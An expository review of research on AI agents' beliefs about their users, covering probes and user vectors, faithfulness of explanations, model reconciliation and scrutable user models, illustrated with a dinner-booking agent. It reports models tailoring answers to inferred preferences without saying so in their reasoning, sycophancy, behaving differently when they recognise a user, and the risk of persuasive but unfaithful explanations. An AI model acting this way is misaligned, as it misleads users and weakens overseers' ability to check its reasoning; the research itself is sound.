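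To test advice, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti placed one remembered fact in the prompt, the sport the user practised, and asked which of two jobs would suit the user better. When the sport was stereotypically male, GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time. The figure for stereotypically female sports is 62.5%, but the paper describes it inconsistently. According to the text, it is the share of male jobs recommended, which makes the gap about 20 points. According to a chart caption, such figures are the share of stereotypical recommendations, which would mean that female sports led to male jobs only 37.5% of the time and that the gap was about 45 points. The sport affected the recommendation under both readings, yet GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time when users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman".

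Nobody outside OpenAI can read GPT-5's internal activity, so the experiment can't show that an inferred gender changed the advice. A language model might connect boxing with construction work without inferring gender. The evidence is stronger for the open models, because the researchers could both read and change those models' internal activity.

### A user vector that can be rewritten

Both of these studies trained their probes on invented users. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, started from about 27,000 ordinary conversations and 31,000 prompts written to get around safety rules. They gave three open models (7 or 8 billion parameters) multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of each user, such as income, education and emotional state. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option, without requiring it to state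 an answer.

Their method then squeezes a conversation's internal activity into a short list of numbers, the user vector, and checks whether that list is enough to recreate the answers. One copy of the language model reads the conversation. A second copy receives only the question and the user vector:

*v* = *Ah*

*h*′ = *g* + *Bv*

In these formulas, *h* is the first copy's activity, *v* is the user vector of 128 numbers, *g* is the second copy's activity, and *h*′ is the second copy's activity after the vector is inserted. The researchers trained the two tables of weights, *A* and *B*, until the second copy answered questions about the user as if it had read the conversation itself. If the first copy inferred that the user had a low income, the second should too.

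The user vector was one thirty-second the size of the original activity, yet probes read the language model's beliefs about the user from it almost as well. Steering through the vector was also more effective at changing those beliefs. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 21% for steering the full activity and 13% for a random change. The edits also affected the model's responses to ordinary requests. For example, changing the inferred income from middle to low moved its travel suggestions toward cheaper options.

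The edits changed 78% of answers about the targeted attribute, but also 37% of answers about the other attributes. A developer who tried to correct an agent's belief about its user's income might also change its assumptions about the user's education or politics, and would have to check all of them.

Most of each user vector was the same for all users. Holmov and colleagues found that the average vector represented a user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral, though the models' confidence in most of these beliefs was low. An agent that knows nothing about its user may start with similar assumptions. These defaults probably reflect who wrote the conversations in the sample, so a different sample might produce different ones.

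One weakness is that the vector was trained to reproduce answers to direct questions, which can mislead. Partly for this reason, Choi and colleagues defined revealed belief by what the language model does in response to later requests. Reading probabilities avoids refusals, but a language model might still favor one answer about a user's income when asked directly and act on another when it recommends hotels.

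### Readings that follow the words

A probe's high accuracy may come from the user's wording. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked this for probes that Chen's team published in 2024. Those probes read age, gender, education and social status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg trained a simple classifier on the words of the same conversations, without access to the language model's internal activity, and it scored 0.92 to 0.98.

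Garg calls the score from the text alone the floor and measures how much of the remaining range a probe covers:

share of range = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, probes that read whether a statement is true had an accuracy of 0.97, against a floor of 0.49. With a ceiling of 1, they covered 0.48/0.51, or 94%, of the range. The user probes had similar accuracies, but their floor was already close to the ceiling because the chatbots playing the users had written the conversations to reveal the attributes, and the words alone were enough to identify them. Garg concludes that the user probes' scores neither establish nor rule out a latent user model.

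Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection with newer probes, which were trained on invented conversations and identified the gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy. This is a harder test, but the researchers don't report how accurately gender can be predicted from the words alone in the same comments, and vocabulary may reveal a good deal there too.

The control test is a better reply, since a classifier that only counts words can't predict what happens when someone changes the model's activity without changing the words. But pushing the activity toward "low income" could simply make words such as "cheap" and "budget" more likely, which would change the suggestions even if the language model had formed no belief about the user. Choi and colleagues' follow-up questions make this explanation less likely when they are only distantly related to the original cue. For example,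 a change from the Eiffel Tower to the Shibuya Crossing should affect advice about currency, licences and travel together.

Invented cues cause a further problem. Holmov and colleagues trained probes like those in *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) on messages that opened with an invented cue about the user.

| Training data for the probes (Llama 3.1 8B) | Score on planted cues | Score on natural conversations |
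|---|---|---|
| Planted cues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The scores average over all values of an attribute, so a probe can't do well by always predicting the most common one. The other two models showed the same drop. Some of it may come from the labels, which for natural conversations were taken from the language model's own output about the user. Even so, a probe that scores 0.99 on "Hi! I'm a vegetarian" might be of little use on months of lunch orders. The finding also casts some doubt on how far Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results apply to everyday chats, a limit they acknowledge.

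Even when a user model is a written profile, the language model still has to interpret it. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined the internal activity of an open model as it read profiles of people who review books and films. The profiles formed clear groups in that activity, and editing a profile's text moved it smoothly. But the groups reflected the profiles' vocabulary and had no relation to what people liked. Among 1,500 users classified by their actual reviews, every group contained about the same mix of romance, crime and action fans.

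The choice of categories limits all of this work. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes could only classify users as male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. Chen and colleagues began with a non-binary category but dropped it because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Probes still assign a category to a user who fits none of them, and may do so with as much apparent confidence as for anyone else. Most of the models were also small by current standards. Among the models in these studies whose activity researchers examined for beliefs about users, the largest had 70 billion parameters, and the researchers found its beliefs harder to verify.

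### Tools for the largest models

Developers of frontier models can read the internal activity of their own systems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a pair of language models that translate Claude's internal activity into text. The first writes a description of the activity, the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone, and both are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate. Researchers don't have to choose in advance which attributes to look for, but the descriptions still mention a user's gender or occupation when the context reveals them.

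The method exposed a mistaken belief about a user. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one such case, the descriptions repeatedly showed Claude treating Russian as the user's first language, well before the message mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. These findings led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They found the same pattern in conversations where Claude had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish.

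The descriptions also contain some inventions, such as references to text that isn't in the conversation, and specific details are wrong more often than general themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it recurs over several tokens, and they confirm important ones by other means. If the descriptions mentioned a meatless diet at every step of a booking, that would be worth following up, but a single mention might be the translator's mistake and not reflect any belief in Claude.

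*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) presents a decoder that first reduces the model's internal activity to a small number of active concepts, then answers questions from those concepts. It worked better than both asking the model directly and using the earlier type of decoder that Transluce had adapted, and it could read attributes of the user.

Written reasoning is a poor substitute for such tools. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) told language models who their user was and gave them tasks unrelated to that person. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, 22 of 24 models became less confident that they would act as they had said they would. Agents often have information about the user's identity anyway. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the language model the email address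 of the user's account.

The effects were mostly small, averaging 1.4 percentage points on that question when one Claude model appeared to be talking to well-known people in AI. In the main experiments, Claude's reasoning mentioned recognizing the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials. Older models mentioned the user more often. In a comparable test, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time and still behaved differently depending on the user. Zhong and colleagues measured only behavior, so they can't say which internal activity in the models produced the change.

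Anthropic now treats this gap between reasoning and behavior as a practical problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to supervise by reading what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that should help within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now monitors its products using tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

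These monitors look for misconduct by the language model. They aren't designed to tell users what the model assumes about them, and users of commercial agents can't access the activity they monitor. The dinner agent's user can instead copy the revealed-belief method by asking what to cook tonight and checking whether every suggestion is meatless. The user would also need to ask the same question in a chat with no personal information, in case the model suggests meatless meals to everyone.

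## Explaining a decision that rests on beliefs about the user

A language model will give a reason for almost any decision when asked. A user who wanted to know what the dinner agent assumed about them could therefore ask why it chose Friday's restaurant, instead of testing it with questions about what to cook. How much they would learn depends on whether the reason includes the belief behind the decision.

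### What an explanation must contain

Suppose the agent answers that the restaurant has good reviews and is near the office. This may be true, but it gives a user who eats meat no reason to object. They will probably accept the booking, and the agent will still wrongly believe that they don't eat meat when it books the next dinner.

Suppose the agent answers, "I think you're vegetarian, because your lunch orders since June contained no meat. I'm about 80% sure. Otherwise I would have booked the grill near your office." A user who eats meat can spot the mistake in the first sentence. They can also see what evidence led to it, so they can reply that they just like the falafel place downstairs, and the agent can stop counting those lunches. The stated confidence shows them that the agent is unsure. The alternative shows them whether the mistake affected this booking. If it didn't, they may not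 bother to correct it.

Including evidence in an explanation is useful because the user often understands what it means when the agent doesn't. In *Co-Designing with Users the Explanations for a Proactive Auto-Response Messaging Agent*, Jain, Farzan and Lee (2023) studied an agent that replied to text messages when it predicted that its user was unavailable. The agent replied for one participant while they were actively using their phone. The participant suspected that it had learned to treat them as unavailable from all the texts they ignored, which were spam and requests for political donations.

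*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) scores agents on similar points, using memories of a user that conflict. Its scoring guide rewards an agent for tracing its reasoning to specific memories and for explaining how different answers from the user would change its recommendation. An agent gets the lowest mark for confidence if it makes one definite recommendation as though it knew the missing context. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of how disabled people experience assistants' memory, one participant also wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark it was drawing on and why it was mentioning that remark now.

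The user can also supply the alternative by asking "Why not the grill?" *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) describes software that answers such questions about formal plans. The software adds the user's suggestion to the planning problem as a requirement, plans again and shows how the new plan differs from the original. A dinner agent could plan an evening at the grill this way and report that the walk would be shorter but that, according to its information, the grill serves nothing the user can eat.

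### How often language models name the belief

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. If an agent chose a restaurant because of a belief about the user's diet, an explanation that cites the restaurant's reviews is unfaithful, even if the reviews are good. Researchers usually test faithfulness by giving a language model a piece of information, checking whether its answer follows that information, and then looking for a mention of the information in the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

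*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them information about the user's outlook, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as it would if an agent had searched the user's email. Another language model then judged whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

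The main measure is the share of answers that follow the preference silently:

silent share = share that follow it × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning mentions the decision to do so in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without mentioning that decision in the reasoning. Across the 15 models, answers followed the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the model received the information about the user. Some of these answers may have matched the preference by chance. To limit this, the researchers counted only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the information.

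All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a user message, with the share of unrecorded decisions 3 to 21 percentage points higher. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Every model recorded its decision least often when the raw material came from a tool, as when an agent retrieves lunch orders from a delivery app.

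Instructions did not reliably fix this. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source, the gap between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about what was in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

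GPT-5.6-Luna, reading the transcripts afterwards, was only moderately good at identifying which answers had followed a preference. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the preference had come from a tool, showing GPT-5.6-Luna the model's reasoning along with the answer made no detectable difference.

Tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, give similar rates. In *Lie to Me* (2026), open-weight reasoning models acknowledged sycophantic hints 53.9% of the time. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed such hints in 45.5% of cases, more often than any other type, and acknowledged them in 43.6%.

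These figures describe the reasoning, which many users never read, and the final answer may contain less. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave models programming tasks along with details about the user. References to the user's nationality were 21.6 points less common in the final responses than in the reasoning, while greetings to the user were 46.2 points more common. A programmer might therefore receive a personal greeting but no sign that the model had considered their nationality. The missing references don't prove that nationality changed the code, but without them the user would not know to check whether it did.

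Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested more directly what the user finds out. Five models answered 100 everyday questions, each paired with stored facts about the user that created a risk. For example, someone with an attached garage asked where to set up a generator out of the rain. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the stored facts made every model omit critical information more often, with the share of such answers rising from 4–16% to 12–64%, depending on the model. Of the answers with critical omissions, 78% to 96% gave no sign that anything was missing. A short answer could still include the critical information, since one model gave the safe distance from the house in a 23-word answer about the generator.

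The reasoning sometimes contained information the user needed. When the stored facts described the user as anxious, DeepSeek V4 Pro decided to leave out specific information because of the user in 61% to 78% of its reasoning traces, compared with 1% when they didn't. Someone reading only the answers would have seen shorter advice and might have assumed it was complete.

Cahyono also tried two remedies on users whose stored facts described them as anxious and fond of short answers, and who asked the model to keep it simple. The first was an instruction to include important information and mention any missing details. This cut silent omissions to between 2% and 8% of answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still left out critical information in 58%, down from 68%. The second had the model list the essential points without seeing the user's profile, then write a simple answer that included them.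 This reduced Gemini's omission rate to 44%. The exact rates are uncertain because language models wrote and checked the questions and graded the answers, and no human experts validated the lists of critical information.

A dinner agent could adapt the second remedy by choosing a restaurant twice, first without its user model and then with it. If the choices differed, that would show that the user model had affected the decision, and the agent could include the first choice in its explanation as an alternative.

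All of these experiments tested written output rather than actions. Gema and colleagues supplied the tool calls themselves, so the models didn't choose what to look up. None of them shows how often an agent would name the belief behind a booking or purchase. The rate could be lower than for answers, because a confirmation message has little room for reasons, or higher if the agent kept a record of every belief it used.

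### Testing an explanation by changing one belief

Developers can check an explanation by running the decision again with one belief changed. For the dinner booking, they would replace "vegetarian" with "eats everything" and keep the request, the date and the available tables the same. Suppose the agent picks a vegetarian restaurant in 18 of 20 runs with the original belief and 6 of 20 with the new one. The belief raised the rate from 30% to 90%, so an explanation that leaves it out is unfaithful. If the explanation cites the restaurant's reviews instead, developers can test that reason by lowering its ratings. If the agent still picks the restaurant just as often, the reviews were not the reason for its choice.

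A single pair of runs, one with the belief and one without it, is not enough to show whether the belief affects the choice. At the rates above, the agent would pick a vegetarian restaurant with the belief and another kind without it in 63% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7), so more than a third of single comparisons would miss a large effect. A single comparison can also suggest an effect where there is none. An agent that picks a vegetarian restaurant half the time, whatever it believes, would give different results in half of all pairs.

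*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) takes this problem into account when it examines whether an agent's memory of earlier tasks caused a failure. It requires more evidence than a difference between two runs, such as a reference to the memory in the agent's reasoning. For beliefs about the user, relying on such references would miss the silent cases that Gema and colleagues counted. Repeating the runs can catch them, but each repetition takes as much computation as making the decision again.

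Swapping a stored belief for an unrelated fact of similar length is a fairer test of its effect than deleting it, because some of the effect may come from the extra text. When Cahyono added three irrelevant lines to Gemini's stored facts, the share of answers with a critical omission rose from 16% to 28%.

Deleting "vegetarian" from the profile may also change little if the agent can still infer it from the lunch orders. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran each request in four versions: with a profile, with retrieved memories, with both and with neither. Testing a dinner agent this way would show which source affected the booking, or whether either was enough on its own. If two beliefs would each have led to the same booking, changing one at a time would make both look irrelevant, so developers need to change them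 together as well.

This method works only for beliefs that somebody thinks to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for other factors that consistently affect a language model's decisions but never appear as a justification in its reasoning. The search found one such factor in Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications. A loan applicant isn't the model's user, but developers could apply the same search to facts about users. Decoders that read latent beliefs could suggest more beliefs to test.

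Looking for the belief in the output would not be enough, because a belief can affect a text without being mentioned in it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a language model never mentioned a memory in a piece of writing, but an automated system could still tell from the text, with better than chance accuracy, that the model had received it.

### What the user already knows

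A list of everything that affected a booking would be too long to read, and the user would already know most of it. To choose what to include, the agent needs to estimate the user's mental model, meaning what the user believes about the agent and its task. This estimate is separate from what the agent believes about the user's diet or budget. For example, a user may know that they eat meat but not know that the agent reads their lunch orders.

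Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this idea into a method. Their example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, move and put the block down, so tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step. The robot can make its plan understandable by correcting one of the person's beliefs, telling them that it can't move unless its arm is tucked in.

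In general, let *R* be the agent's model of the situation, *H* the user's, and π the agent's plan. *C*(π, *R*) is what the plan costs according to *R*, and *C*\*(*R*) is the cost of the best possible plan according to *R*. The plan needs explaining when

*C*(π, *R*) = *C*\*(*R*) but *C*(π, *H*) > *C*\*(*H*)

In other words, the plan is the best one under the agent's model but not under the user's. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns *H* into a new model *H*′, under which the plan is the best one:

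*C*(π, *H*′) = *C*\*(*H*′)

Every correction has to agree with *R*. The ideal explanation is the smallest set that works.

For Friday's dinner, let a restaurant's penalty be the walk in minutes, plus 40 if the user can't eat the food. The user expects the agent to know that they eat everything and to book the grill, which is five minutes away, but the agent has booked a vegetarian restaurant 15 minutes away. The agent's model contains three beliefs that the user's doesn't: that the user is vegetarian, that a nearby Thai restaurant puts fish sauce in every dish, and that roadworks add two minutes to the walk to the grill.

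| Corrections to the user's model | Grill | Thai | Vegetarian | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 15 | Grill |
| Roadworks | 7 | 10 | 15 | Grill |
| Fish sauce | 5 | 10 | 15 | Grill |
| User is vegetarian | 45 | 10 | 15 | Thai |
| User is vegetarian, fish sauce | 45 | 50 | 15 | Vegetarian |

No single correction makes the vegetarian restaurant the best choice. The smallest explanation combines the user's diet with the fish sauce and leaves out the roadworks because they don't affect the result.

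The table treats the diet as certain. At a confidence of 0.8, the expected cost of the grill under the agent's model is 7 + 0.8 × 40, or 39, still far above 15. The grill becomes the better choice only if the agent's confidence falls below 0.2. The agent could include this threshold in its explanation, so the user would know that a vague "I'm not that strict" might not change the booking.

A small explanation can stop working when the user learns more. The person watching the robot might later learn that it must also crouch before moving, but not that tucking in the arm makes it crouch. The plan would then look wrong again because it has no separate step for crouching. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a larger explanation that no further correction can undermine. The dinner explanation already has this property, since learning about the roadworks would only make the grill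 look worse.

In tests on standard planning problems, the smallest explanations were often much shorter than the full list of differences. Two or three corrections out of ten were enough in block-stacking problems, though nearly all of the differences mattered in delivery problems. Finding the smallest explanation could also be slow. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

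The researchers assumed that the robot had the person's model, written in the same formal language as its own. A personal agent built on a language model may have neither its own model nor its user's in that form, so it would have to estimate what the user knows, for example from the settings they have opened or the questions they have asked.

### When the user is right and the agent is wrong

The table lists both the user's diet and the fish sauce as corrections to the user's model. The agent may well know more than the user about the Thai restaurant's kitchen. But if the user eats meat, the agent wrongly corrects them about their own diet. Every correction has to agree with the agent's model, so the method can never show that the agent is wrong. That restriction is reasonable when a robot explains how its own arm works, but not when an agent explains its beliefs about someone else.

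Part of the solution is for the agent to present the belief as its own. "I believe you're vegetarian" explains the booking as well as "You are vegetarian" does, and it is true even if the user eats meat. The user can accept the explanation and reject the belief. The correction then goes from the user to the agent, which changes its model, plans again and books the grill, now at a cost of 7.

Chakraborti and colleagues note that a person could respond to an explanation by negotiating a change to the robot's model. When nobody knows the truth, they add, the person and the robot might have to consider several possible models and narrow them down in conversation. Their algorithms, however, only correct the person.

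In a two-way explanation, the agent would treat each difference according to whether it or the user was better placed to know. It could report the fish sauce, which it found on the menu, but it should ask the user about the diet. Jain and colleagues make a similar point about their messaging agent. Its users knew why they hadn't answered a message, while the agent could only detect conditions that tended to go with not answering, such as a dark room.

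Showing the evidence also helps when users misdescribe themselves. If someone says they are vegetarian but orders chicken every Thursday, the agent can point to those orders and ask what they meant, without having to decide whether the description is accurate.

### Explanation as a conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, extend the conversational approach to what they call agentic interpretability, in which a language model proactively helps someone understand it over several turns of conversation. It tracks what that person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to help them build a better mental model of the language model. The researchers compare the language model to a teacher who judges a lesson by what the student has understood. They contrast this approach with "inspective" methods, such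 as probes, which examine the inside of a model without its help.

Suppose the dinner agent's user keeps shortening the maximum walking distance in the settings, hoping to get the grill. An agent that only answered questions would keep booking the nearest vegetarian restaurant. The kind of agent Kim and colleagues propose would notice that the user had misunderstood the reason for its choices and would mention its belief about the user's diet without being asked.

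The proposal is an argument with hypothetical examples. The researchers acknowledge that it depends on a cooperative model and that a conversation may miss important behavior that a systematic inspection would find. They consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes uses in which a model might be deceptive.

They also acknowledge that language models often don't know why they behave as they do. This is a serious objection for personal agents even when no one is being deceived. An agent could adapt its explanation well to what the user knows and still wrongly give the reviews as its reason, because it has no access to the real one. Conversation would help more if the agent could consult a log of the beliefs it had used or rerun the decision before answering.

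The agent can also be wrong about what the user knows. If it assumes the user knows that it reads their lunch orders, it will leave that out of its explanation, and the user may never ask about the evidence. The explanation then depends on another belief about the user that the user can't see. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a summary at the end of a conversation, which would at least give the user something to check.

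Methods of explaining are also hard to compare because each conversation goes differently. Kim and colleagues propose measuring what people can do after an explanation, such as predict how the model will behave in a new case. Language models could stand in for human participants in early tests, though the aim is to teach people.

### What users did with explanations

In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) studied what affected people's trust in CALO, a personal assistant that learned from its users, as they tested it. The researchers expected people to make little use of such assistants unless they could trust what the assistants did.

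Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, measured what people gained from an explanation of how a music recommender works. For five days, 62 people used AuPair, a recommender they could steer by rating songs or asking for more or less of a style. Everyone got a 15-minute introduction to the controls. About half then spent another 15 minutes learning how the system decided that two artists were similar and where it got its descriptions of artists.

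The people with the extra training understood the system better, both right away and five days later. The others, who did not get this explanation, understood it no more accurately after using it, but their confidence that they understood it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost the same as the trained group's 5.3.

The benefits beyond understanding were less clear. The group with extra training was not significantly more satisfied with the music. People whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting the system had been worth the effort, but the improvement explained only 7% of the variation in how worthwhile participants found it. Confidence in using computers rose for 22 of the 30 people with the extra training and 16 of the 32 without it. Kulesza and colleagues tested the 22 of 30 against an even split. Comparing the two groups directly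 gives a *p*-value of about 0.06, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The training did not make the system feel more demanding to use, which is some reassurance for designers who worry about overwhelming people. But the training covered how AuPair worked in general, so the study can't show whether explaining a single recommendation helps users notice a false belief AuPair has about them.

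The messaging agent in Jain and colleagues' study judged its users' availability, and they could check its decisions against their own experience. Fourteen people used it for two weeks, then met in pairs to design the explanations they would have liked. They had all been guessing how it worked, and some guesses were wrong. One person saw a camera icon on their phone and concluded that the agent used the camera, while another thought it read their messages. Such guesses sometimes led people to ask for controls they didn't need.

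Participants mainly wanted explanations for things they hadn't expected, including times when the agent failed to reply. They also wanted to change what the agent did next. One said that knowing the reason was little use by itself and asked, "how do I make it stop doing that?" A pair of participants designed an explanation with a thumbs-down button that would lead to a question about what the agent should do instead. The study collected these designs but didn't test them, so it doesn't show whether they would have worked.

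Some explanations also reach people other than the user. In the same study, the agent's automatic replies gave the user's contacts a reason, such as the phone being in a dark place, and one participant thought their friends would wonder what that had to do with answering a text. The dinner agent could tell its user that it had noticed months of meatless lunches, but it needs to give the client only the address and the time.

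### Explanations that persuade without informing

An agent that knows what its user believes can also work out what would convince them. In the restaurant example, an honest explanation needs two corrections, but the agent could make the vegetarian restaurant the best choice in the user's model with the single false claim that it is three minutes away. Chakraborti and colleagues rule this out by requiring every correction to agree with the agent's model. They point out that a planner could otherwise give explanations it knew to be false.

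Model reconciliation checks whether the plan makes sense to the user after the explanation, so it can accept a reason that is true but had no effect on the decision. Suppose an agent books a restaurant because of the user's diet and ignores reviews, which the user cares about a great deal. Mentioning the restaurant's good reviews would be truthful and might make the booking look like the best choice to the user. Finding out whether the explanation is faithful requires changing the agent's belief about the user and checking whether its choice changes.

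Language models may tend to give such reasons. Wang and colleagues found that giving 13 models a user's profile and past conversations made their sycophancy scores worse by 61.7% on average. The scores measured agreement with the user's opinions and preferences, not explanations, but a model that adjusts its opinions to match a user's could also adjust its reasons to suit the user. Zheng and colleagues' study suggested that feeling understood may also make people check less carefully.

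User satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation, since a persuasive explanation would score well whether or not the booking was right. A better test would be to show people explanations of both right and wrong bookings, and check whether they rejected more of the wrong bookings without also rejecting more of the right ones.

Another option is to have people predict what the agent would do if a fact changed, as Kim and colleagues suggest. Someone who had read only about the good reviews would wrongly predict the same restaurant for a user who eats meat. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) automates this test by having one language model predict how another will answer a slightly altered question. In one version, the predicting model isn't given the other's explanation, which provides a baseline for judging whether the explanation helps with prediction.

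### Which decisions to explain

An agent that sorts messages and drafts replies may make dozens of small decisions a day. Jain and colleagues warn that explaining all of them could overload people and lead them to ignore the explanations, as most do with privacy policies.

An explanation, like a question, is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds the effort it takes, in this case the effort of reading it:

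benefit = chance that the belief is false × increase in the chance of catching the mistake × loss avoided by catching it

In the earlier example, catching a wrong dinner booking in time saved the user 40. Suppose naming the belief raises the share of mistakes the user catches from 61% to 90%, an increase of 0.29. At a confidence of 0.8, the belief has a 0.2 chance of being wrong, so the expected benefit of naming it is 0.2 × 0.29 × 40, or about 2.3. For a sandwich, where catching the mistake saves only 2, the benefit is about 0.1. If the effort of reading the explanation is equivalent to a loss of 0.5, the agent should explain the dinner but not the sandwich.

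Explaining a belief has a larger benefit if the agent uses that belief to order a sandwich every day. One explanation that led the user to correct the belief could prevent 30 bad lunches, which raises the benefit to about 3.5. An agent can therefore save its user a lot of reading by explaining a belief once, when it first affects decisions, rather than with every order.

The agent could also limit how much the user has to read by explaining only when asked, but this fails for mistakes that look normal. The participants in Jain and colleagues' study wanted explanations when the agent surprised them. A pleasant vegetarian restaurant with good reviews would surprise few users, even among those who wanted steak. The agent can't rely on the user to ask, so it has to work out whether the booking would have been different without the belief. If so, the confirmation needs one more line: "I chose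 a vegetarian place because I think you don't eat meat."

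## What users can see, correct and demand by law

A user who reads "I think you don't eat meat" in Friday's confirmation knows that the agent is wrong. To fix the mistake for good, they need to find out where the agent stores the belief, what it is based on and how to change it. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, calls a user model scrutable if it lets users do this. Her example is Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper. If it shows her a story about a Flipper movie, she should be able to look up the system's estimate of how much she likes such movies and the evidence behind it. She might find that she had given several of them high ratings, or that an online service had passed on her orders.

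Judy Kay's main reason is that people should feel in control. Someone who knows that a system has adapted a page to them will naturally wonder what other people see and whether they are missing out. The dinner agent's user might wonder about the restaurants the agent left off the list.

A scrutable agent lets users see what it has stored, see what it has inferred, and change what it does. For example, a user could see months of stored lunch orders, see that the agent has inferred with 0.8 confidence that they are vegetarian, and have it book a grill next time. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. A download of every lunch order would not reveal the inference, and a user who deleted the inference might still be booked into a vegetarian restaurant.

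### Controls that people could not find

Kay's colleagues at the University of Sydney built a teaching website, Tutor3, to be scrutable. Students answered eight questions about their goals and interests, and the site added or removed lesson passages based on their answers. Each adapted page had a link, "How was this page adapted to you?", to a version that showed the added passages in green and the removed ones in red.

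*How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes a test with five people, who each played the same invented student. All five understood that the answers controlled the lessons, but three needed help to find the link to the explanation. A fourth never had to look for it, because a browser fault had already opened the explanation. One person couldn't work out how to get back to the questions. Another at first believed they had no influence over the lessons, although a message on the screen said they did.

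Tutor3 was the third version, and its designers had already rebuilt the explanations because people could not use those in the second. In a field trial of the first version, 113 students registered and 29% of them explored how the lessons adapted. Of those, 27%, or about nine students, checked what the system had added or left out. The user model held eight answers, all supplied by the user, whereas a personal agent may hold thousands of statements that its user has never seen.

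People who can find the controls may also lack the time to use them. *User Modeling Meets Usability Goals*, a 2005 talk by Anthony Jameson, describes a guide that directed shoppers around a mall. Five people tried a version that explained its recommendations. They liked the idea, but most said they had too little time to read the explanations and preferred to follow the guide blindly. Jameson predicted that people would learn when an explanation was worth checking. The dinner agent's user, for example, might come to check only the bookings with a large deposit.

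### Where a correction can get lost

If the user finds the belief and types, "I eat meat. I just like the falafel place," the effect of the correction depends on how the agent stores its user model.

| Where the belief is | What the correction does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch orders that the agent searches | Adds a note to the records | The search for Friday's dinner returns the orders but not the note |
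| Readable profile | Replaces the word "vegetarian" | A background process rewrites the profile from old chats and puts the word back |
| Typed field or graph | Sets the diet to "eats everything" | Entries that the agent derived from the diet, such as "avoids steakhouses", remain |
| Learned vector | Nothing, unless the system can turn the sentence into new numbers | The numbers change only as the user's behavior does |
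| Changed weights | Nothing, until the developer trains the model again | A written instruction overrides the old training for some requests but not others |
| The language model's internal activity | Informs the model for as long as the sentence is in its input | In a new chat, the model infers the diet again from another falafel order |

A vector can be very slow to change. Suppose one of its numbers is the share of the user's lunches that were meatless, and all 60 lunches the agent has recorded were meatless. The user would have to order meat at the next 60 lunches to bring the share down to half. A system that gave recent orders more weight would adapt faster, but a single week of meatless lunches would also skew it more.

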